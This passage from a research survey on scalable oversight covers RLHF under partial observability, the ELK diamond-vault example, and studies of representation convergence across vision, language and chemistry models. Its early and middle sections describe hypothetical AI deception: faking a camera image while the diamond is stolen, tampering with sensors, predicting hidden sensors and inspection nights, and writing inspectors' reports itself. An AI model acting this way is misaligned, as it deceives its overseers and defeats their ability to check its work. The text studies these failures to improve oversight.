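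G_obs(s) = Σ B(s'|o) · G(s')

Lang and colleagues assume that the person is more likely to choose an option the more its expected return exceeds the other's, following a fixed S-shaped curve. If each sequence always produces the same observation, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns G_obs instead of G, up to a constant, so the AI is trained to do what looks best to the person.

Two kinds of failure can result. Overestimation is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't, and underestimation is the reverse. Compared with a reference policy, an AI's policy shows:

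- deceptive inflation, if average overestimation is higher and the policy looks better to the person
- overjustification, if average underestimation is lower and the policy is actually worse

Lang and colleagues prove that when RLHF's best policy is not truly optimal, it must show at least one of two failures, higher average overestimation or lower average underestimation, relative to any truly optimal policy that RLHF would reject. For any policy, average G_obs minus average G equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. This difference is larger for RLHF's policy because it has a higher average G_obs and a lower average G than the optimal one.

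In the vault, suppose the person values a night at 100 if the diamond is safe and 0 otherwise. The person knows how common photographs are, so they assign an expected value of 97.8 to a night when the screen shows a diamond. Suppose the best possible guard keeps the diamond safe on 90% of nights and leaves every theft visible. Its average return is 90, but the person estimates it at 88. An AI that gives the diamond away and shows a photograph every night has a return of 0, but the person estimates it at 97.8, so RLHF selects this AI over the guard. This is deceptive inflation, and it also meets the definition of overjustification because the person slightly underestimated the honest guard.

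Lang and colleagues give an example of overjustification on its own. An AI has to install the software package NumPy, and a successful installation normally leaves no message in the log. If the person tends to take a missing message as a sign that the AI skipped the installation, RLHF trains the AI to produce a long log that the person would rather not read.

### When feedback reveals what people value

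A training method that knew the person's beliefs could allow for them. Lang and colleagues show that the person's choices would then determine G up to a constant if and only if every hidden error in G is constant. An error is hidden if some assignment of rewards to individual states produces it and it leaves the person's expected return unchanged after every possible observation. Lang and colleagues call the set of hidden errors the ambiguity.

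The vault has such an ambiguity if hidden theft and open theft can have different values. The person's choices show only that a diamond on the screen is worth 97.8 more to them than an empty pedestal. They believe there is a 2 in 92 chance that a diamond on the screen is a photograph. Their choices would therefore fit either a safe diamond worth 100 and a hidden theft worth 0, or a safe diamond worth 0 and a hidden theft worth 4,500. An AI trained on the second interpretation would use a photograph every night.

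Lang and colleagues tested both kinds of training with a simulated person whose beliefs they knew. In three of four settings, training that allowed for those beliefs found the best policy and standard RLHF did not. In the fourth, both methods taught the AI to hide error messages, because the feedback did not determine the value of hiding them. One of the three successful settings also had some ambiguity, and they attribute the success there to luck.

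When there is no ambiguity, a small enough mistake about the person's beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred return. The constant of proportionality can be very large if two different return functions would produce almost the same feedback. Even so, this result tolerates mistakes about beliefs better than the translation theorem tolerates disagreement about observables.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces beliefs about whole sequences of events with beliefs about features, such as whether the diamond is in the vault. A sequence's return is the sum of its features, weighted by the value the person places on each. The person rates an observation by applying the same values to the features they believe are present.

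This removes the ambiguity in the vault if the person cares only whether the diamond is there. Hidden and open theft must then have the same value. When the screen shows a diamond, the chance that the real one is safe is 97.8%, so a gap of 97.8 between the two ratings implies a gap of 100 between a safe diamond and a missing one.

Lang and Forré call a model of the person's beliefs complete if it leaves no ambiguity. A model is complete if the features of every possible sequence are a weighted sum of the features the person believes they see in various observations. This condition is also necessary if nothing is known in advance about the person's values.

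In one example, a person rates blocks of computer code. One block is valid but contains a security flaw that the person misses. If the person never notices a flaw in any block, a learner can't tell from the ratings how much they dislike flaws, and could conclude that flaws are good. Adding one valid block with a flaw that the person does notice solves the problem, because the difference between the two blocks' ratings is the value the person places on a flaw. The person can still miss the first flaw, as long as the learner knows they missed it.

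Redundancy is stricter than completeness in one respect. It requires each observable to reveal the value of a concept in every case, while completeness requires ratings across many cases to reveal how much the person cares about the concept. In the vault, the video never proves that the diamond is safe, yet the ratings can still show that the person wants it to be. But to use that preference, the learner has to know whether the diamond is in the vault on a given night. Lang and Forré assume that the learned return function has access to the whole sequence of events, whereas natural latents concern the earlier step of finding the concept in the AI's model.

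### A model that covers the human's features

Nobody has a list of all the features a person uses, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement. One model covers another if it can produce every pair of return function and ratings that the other can produce from a single set of values. If a model is complete and covers the person's true model, any values in it that reproduce the person's ratings give the correct return function.

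Covering holds if a single linear function converts the model's features into the person's. The same function must work for the features actually present in each sequence and for those the person believes are present in each observation. As in the translation theorem, human concepts are then functions of the AI's variables. Wentworth and Lorell derive the function's existence from mediation and redundancy, whereas Lang and Forré assume that a linear one exists. Because Lang and Forré don't require redundancy, their assumption can include "in the vault", which is not redundant over the video. Their evidence is that researchers have found many human concepts represented linearly in neural networks. This makes the assumption plausible for familiar concepts but doesn't guarantee it for any particular one.

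They suggest using a large AI model's internal activations as the features. In the vault example, researchers would show the model only the video and fit a linear formula to predict the person's ratings from its activations. They would then give the model the vibration and weight data as well, and apply the same formula to its new activations. Nobody would have to identify the activations that represent the diamond.

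The method works only if the model, when it sees just the video, has the same beliefs about the features as the person. This is most plausible when the person lacks the data and the model would understand the video no better than they do. If the model can spot a photograph that fools the person, Lang and Forré suggest prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier version from its training. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and say it is unclear whether a model that imitates a person in its answers also imitates them in its activations. They have no version of the theory for models that cover the person's features only approximately.

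### More instruments

Giving the person the vibration and weight readings adds two shared observables, each of which nearly settles whether the diamond is in the vault. More sensors can reduce the error further if they fail independently. For example, if ten such sensors are split into two groups of five and each sensor misses one hidden theft in ten, each group leaves only about five millionths of a bit of uncertainty. If the same trick fools all ten, each group still leaves 0.02 bits, and so would a group of a thousand. The sensors then share information about whether they report a diamond, rather than whether it is there, so the original problem remains.

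Christiano and colleagues favour having many independent sensors but do not want to rely on them. They consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect a diamond from the AI guarding it, and sensors may stop being enough when the AI carries out sophisticated plans.

The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* examines a proposal to keep some sensors out of the predictor's training data and have people consult them when labeling cases. The center worries that the AI could infer where those sensors are, predict their readings and report what a person would conclude from all of them. One reader replied that an AI trained only on data from before the sensors existed would be unlikely to plan for them. Another proposed using hidden sensors only to check whether some other method was working, much as researchers use held-out test data.

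People could also run new experiments after the AI has acted, but the center notes that an AI might tamper with the equipment or the results. The effort needed to expose tampering also does not reliably show how serious it is. Suppose an AI that spends 10N + 100 steps on tampering leaves a state that takes N steps to undo. Simple tampering that takes 200 steps can be undone in 10, while tampering that takes 3,100 steps needs 300 to undo. Since an honest vault can be tampered with in only 200 steps, a search for short sequences of actions that make something look wrong would rate it as more suspicious than the vault that took 3,100 steps to tamper with.

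People also need to know how to interpret the instrument readings. *some hacky elk ideas*, a forum post, points out that the predictor can recognise signs of upcoming tampering that people would not know to look for. This is like reading the two coded notes without knowing how the coins landed. If a person can't tell a drill from a passing lorry in the vibration record, the record does little to settle the question for them, although it may settle it for the AI. They need an explanation of the signal and, if it comes from the AI, a reason to trust it.

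No possible sensor could detect some kinds of tampering. The center imagines tiny machines that replace everything in a room with copies and fake the result of almost any experiment, including the sound and yolk when someone breaks an egg. The center offers this extreme case as a possibility and does not estimate how likely it is.

In less extreme cases, someone can open the vault. If inspectors do this on a randomly chosen 5% of nights, they have about a 95% chance of catching at least one of 60 hidden thefts. On inspected nights, "in the vault" becomes something both the person and the AI observe. The inspections lose their value if the AI can predict the inspection nights, or can stop the inspectors and write their report itself.

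## What learning systems trained on different data have in common

If systems trained on different data come to represent the world in similar ways, people and AIs may share more concepts than the translation theorem guarantees, even without inspections. Researchers have looked for such similarity by comparing neural networks with no training data in common, such as one trained only on images and another trained only on text.

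### Photographs and captions

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on one statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. Huh and colleagues tested this on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. A vision model turned each image into a list of numbers, and a language model did the same for each caption. For each captioned image, they used these lists to find the ten nearest images and the ten nearest captions. The score is the average fraction of these neighbours that match. It is 1 if all of them match and about 0.01 if they match only by chance.

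Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the highest score was only 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong or poor alignment. Suppose two models sort the 1,024 items into the same 16 equal categories but arrange the items within each category in unrelated ways. Each item then has 63 others in its category, and two random choices of ten from those 63 overlap by 10/63 on average, or about 0.16. A score of 0.16 therefore requires only about four bits of shared structure.

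Huh and colleagues also proved that certain learners converge in an idealised world where images and captions each correspond one-to-one with underlying events. A learner trained to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time learns how much more often they occur together than chance predicts. This measure is the same for images and captions, so both learners find the same similarities between events. But in such a world each image determines its caption, and the event is an exact natural latent over the two. The proof doesn't cover an observer whose data leave something out. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that the mutual information between two kinds of input limits how far their representations can align.

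Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with larger collections. With 15 million captioned images to choose neighbours from, the score between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on collections of one million and 15 million. When they counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, the score between vision and language models stayed stable. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but not fine detail. For a captioned photograph of a car, a vision model may pick out cars in the same pose, while a language model may pick out captions about the same make.

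The score is lower in the larger collection, but it is about 12,000 times what chance would produce, compared with 14 times in the small one, so it doesn't show that the models share less than the small test suggested. Koepke and colleagues disregard comparisons with chance because identical representations would agree at every level of detail. That is a fair objection to the claim that models are converging on one representation, but natural latents require only a partial overlap. The figure of 12,000 still overstates the overlap, because most of the surviving matches were near-duplicates, such as two crops of the same picture.

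More detailed captions increase the agreement between vision and language models, but not to the level found between vision models. Koepke and colleagues used captions of up to 500 words, written by Google's AI model Gemini for a standard set of photographs, and compared how vision and language models ranked the distances between all the items. Agreement between vision and language models stopped improving at 100 to 250 words, when it was 51–58% of the level between vision models. It was highest, at 0.75, when they kept only the three main directions of variation in each model, and fell to 0.55 when they included all directions.

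Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer align more closely with vision as they become more capable, at least when capability is measured by reasoning tests. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, recovered the trend by using better captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between alignment and scores on a general-knowledge test was 0.46 with Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after they shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. But they measured alignment using ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, so their result concerns the broad structure that Koepke and colleagues had already accepted.

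Other experiments test whether one model's concepts have any effect inside another. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) found the direction in a language model's internal state that most increases the model's tendency to produce each word. They did the same for the categories in 19 image classifiers that had never seen text. They fitted a rotation from one set of directions to the other using about 585 category names, then tested it on 120 new categories.

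Adding a rotated direction from a language model to a classifier's internal state multiplied the odds of the intended category by about 20 on average. All 437 pairs of models showed an effect, both from language model to classifier and from classifier to language model. In log-odds, however, the effect on the classifier was only 23% of what its own direction achieved, and the figure for transfers the other way was 20%. About two-thirds of the effect also went to closely related categories, which again suggests that the models share mostly broad distinctions.

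### Molecules described in different ways

Chemists can describe a molecule with a string of characters that records its atoms and bonds, or with the three-dimensional coordinates of its atoms. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models that take strings, coordinates, protein sequences, protein structures or ordinary text. Their main measure is a variant of the nearest-neighbour score. On small molecules, models that take strings matched each other better than they matched models that take coordinates, but some of these mixed pairs scored higher than any pair of vision and language models in the 2024 study. Pairs of protein models in which one takes sequences and the other takes structures scored nearly twice as high as the best mixed pairs for small molecules.

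The small molecules were all close to their lowest-energy shapes, so the strings contained most of the relevant information in the coordinates. This makes the comparison similar to the one-to-one case in Huh and colleagues' proof. The comparison is weaker evidence about cases where one observer has a lot of information that the other lacks.

Edamadaka and colleagues also found that the better models predicted the energies of materials, the more closely they resembled the best model. All the models in that comparison read coordinates, so the result covers different training sets and designs but not different kinds of input. In a similar comparison on small molecules, MACE-OFF was an exception. It predicted energies well but had little in common with the other good models.

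Edamadaka and colleagues measured how much information one model's representation contains about another's by taking each structure's nearest neighbour in the first model and checking how near it was in the second. Like translation, this measure can give different results in the two directions. On materials similar to those in the training data, the weaker models' representations contained largely unrelated information, and models with the same training data resembled each other more than models with the same architecture.

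On larger, unfamiliar molecules, nearly all the models had almost the same information, but they predicted energies poorly. Architecture now mattered more than training data. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models' representations had collapsed and lacked features needed to describe these molecules. Two models can therefore have very similar representations because they lack the same features.

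### Similarity without a natural latent

The comparisons above measured neither redundancy nor mediation, and similarity scores are a poor substitute.

Suppose 1,000 scenes are evenly divided between those with a dog and those without. Each image and each caption shows whether there is a dog, and they have nothing else in common. Both models group the dog scenes together, but each arranges them by details found only in its own data. A dog scene's ten nearest neighbours in one model then overlap with its ten nearest in the other by about 10/499, for a score of 0.02, even though the presence of a dog is an exact natural latent.

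A perfect score is also possible without mediation. Suppose every image and caption reveals an animal's exact size and the country where it lives, and that size and country are independent. If both models represent only the size, their neighbours always match. Size is redundant, but it doesn't explain why the image and the caption agree about the country.

The measure also penalises differences that don't prevent translation. The theorem allows any function from one latent to another, so two models can arrange the same details differently and each model's concepts can still determine the other's. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, scored lower in Herbst and colleagues' tests than some pairs of separately trained vision and language models.

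Models can score high on measures of similarity without any training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Braun et al., 2026) compared language models using centred kernel alignment, which measures whether two models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612. These models all received the same inputs, so the result is only a warning about the measure.

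Researchers could test a proposed latent directly on paired images and captions. They could train one network to predict the latent from the image and another to predict it from the caption, which would put an upper limit on each redundancy error. They could then check whether the image still helps to predict the caption once the latent is known.

### Separating the shared part from the rest

Some methods look for the shared variables themselves. In *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the example is a patient who has an X-ray, an MRI scan and a blood test, each of which reveals only part of the patient's condition. The hidden variables are z1 to zN, and each view depends on some of them:

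xk = fk(the hidden variables visible in view k)

The theorem assumes that each fk is smooth and invertible, so a view determines all of its own variables. It also assumes that the hidden variables have a smooth probability density that is positive almost everywhere, which rules out any hidden variable being an exact function of the others. The learner must also have examples in which the views were recorded together.

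The learner trains a separate encoder for each view. One part of the training objective makes the encoders' outputs agree, which removes anything that only one view shows. The other part spreads the outputs as evenly as possible, which stops the encoders from discarding shared information. Yao and colleagues prove that each encoder then recovers exactly the variables that all the views share, up to a smooth, invertible relabelling.

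A learner can isolate smaller groups of shared variables by comparing different sets of views. Suppose views 1 and 2 share z1, z2, z3 and z5, while views 1 and 3 share z1, z2, z3 and z4. The learner can isolate z1, z2 and z3 because both pairs of views share them. It can also isolate z5 if z5 is independent of those three. In simulations with independent variables, the encoders' outputs explained almost all the variation in the shared variables and almost none in the private ones.

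The theorem assumes redundancy, since every view determines its variables exactly, but it doesn't require mediation. Suppose one view shows z1 and z2, the other shows z1 and z3, and z2 and z3 are correlated even when z1 is known. The method recovers z1, but z1 leaves part of the correlation between the views unexplained, so it isn't an exact natural latent. In the earlier Gaussian model of two cameras, the feeds share no exact variable, so the method has nothing to recover. Yao and colleagues leave open what a learner can discover from views recorded at different times, as a human's and an AI's often are.

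*Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to measuring redundancy. An autoencoder compresses data into a code and then reconstructs the data from it. The paper's autoencoder splits the code for each of two images into a common part and a private part. Training penalises differences between the two common parts, and penalises private information more heavily than common information, so that shared information goes into the common part.

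They tested it on pairs of computer-generated images that showed an object of the same size and shape from the same angle, with independently chosen colours. The table gives the information they recovered from each part of the code:

| Factor | Shared by both images? | Information available (bits) | Recovered from common part (bits) | Recovered from private part (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | 3.00 | 2.73 | 0.19 |
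| Shape | Yes | 2.00 | 1.98 | 0.37 |
| Viewing angle | Yes | 3.91 | 3.83 | 0.19 |
| Floor colour | No | 3.32 | 0 | 3.31 |
| Wall colour | No | 3.32 | 0 | 3.31 |
| Object colour | No | 3.32 | 0 | 3.31 |

The common part leaves at most about 0.37 of the 8.91 shared bits undetermined. Because the network computes the common part from one image, this figure is also an upper limit on the redundancy error of the three shared factors taken together. These factors mediate exactly because the colours are independent. The test therefore shows that a network can find a natural latent in images, although the experimenters had built this one in.

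Keeping each observer's private information matters when one observer's sensors detect something important that the other's miss. Kleinman and colleagues also trained a network only to match pairs of images of the same digit, each rotated by a random amount. They could recover the digit from the network's output but not the rotation, whereas their own method kept both.

Shared information often can't be separated cleanly from the rest, as *Lossy Common Information in a Learnable Gray-Wyner Network* (de Andrade, Harell and Bajić, 2026) shows for data compression. The paper studies a system with one common channel and a private channel for each of two tasks. If the common channel carries too much, each receiver gets information it doesn't need. If it carries too little, the system sends some information twice. The system can minimize both kinds of waste at once only if the shared information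 separates completely from the rest.

In the earlier example of a bit and a copy that is wrong 10% of the time, sending both bits together takes at least 1.469 bits on average. With a code that achieves this minimum, separate receivers for the two bits must collect at least 2.342 bits in total, although they would need only 2 if each bit had its own code. The extra 0.342 bits equal the two observers' total remainder when a latent explains the whole correlation. The experiments of de Andrade and colleagues mainly concern different tasks on the same images, so they don't show what models with different inputs would learn.

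### Why representations converge

Huh and colleagues attribute the convergence of representations to the data all coming from the same world. They argue that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, that larger networks are more likely to find the best of these, and that training favours simple solutions. But they say convergence may also occur partly because researchers often try to build systems that reason like people and prefer designs that run well on the available hardware.

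Human choices also shape the data. A vision model and a language model may both learn about cars because people photograph cars and write about them. If so, the models converge on what people record, and systems trained on other data might not converge with them.

The two explanations are hard to separate with photographs and text, because these are records of the world made by people. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that the alignment between vision and language models reflects subtle distinctions that people make. Either explanation would predict this result.

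Some of Murphy and Brostow's results suggest that the similarity between models comes from human categories. Their classifiers learned from labels that people chose. Vision models trained without such labels still resembled language models in their internal activity, but not in the directions that affect their outputs, where they scored 0.140, below the 0.174 of a baseline with randomised layers.

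The molecular models provide evidence for both sides. The agreement between models trained on strings and models trained on coordinates, rather than on photographs or captions, suggests that the structure of molecules matters. But chemists chose which molecules to include, and many of the coordinate models learned from simulations with similar approximations to quantum mechanics. The second explanation would predict the strong effects of training data on familiar structures and of architecture on unfamiliar ones.

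A better test would use sensors whose readings people neither select nor label. One model could learn from magnetic and chemical readings taken at random times in a forest, and another from sound recordings made at other times. The models should have different architectures and training objectives. Researchers would then record both kinds of data at the same time, use these recordings only for testing, and compare the trained models with untrained ones.

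If the world causes the models to converge, they should become more similar as each gets better at predicting its own data. If human selection or common training methods cause the convergence, the similarity should stay near the untrained level or depend mainly on the architecture. A negative result would mean little unless the two sets of readings had something in common, so researchers would need to estimate their mutual information and vary it, for example by moving the sensors closer together. They should also measure redundancy and mediation on the paired recordings, since a rise in similarity alone would not show that the models had found a natural latent. Even this test could not completely remove human influence, because people would still design and place the sensors.
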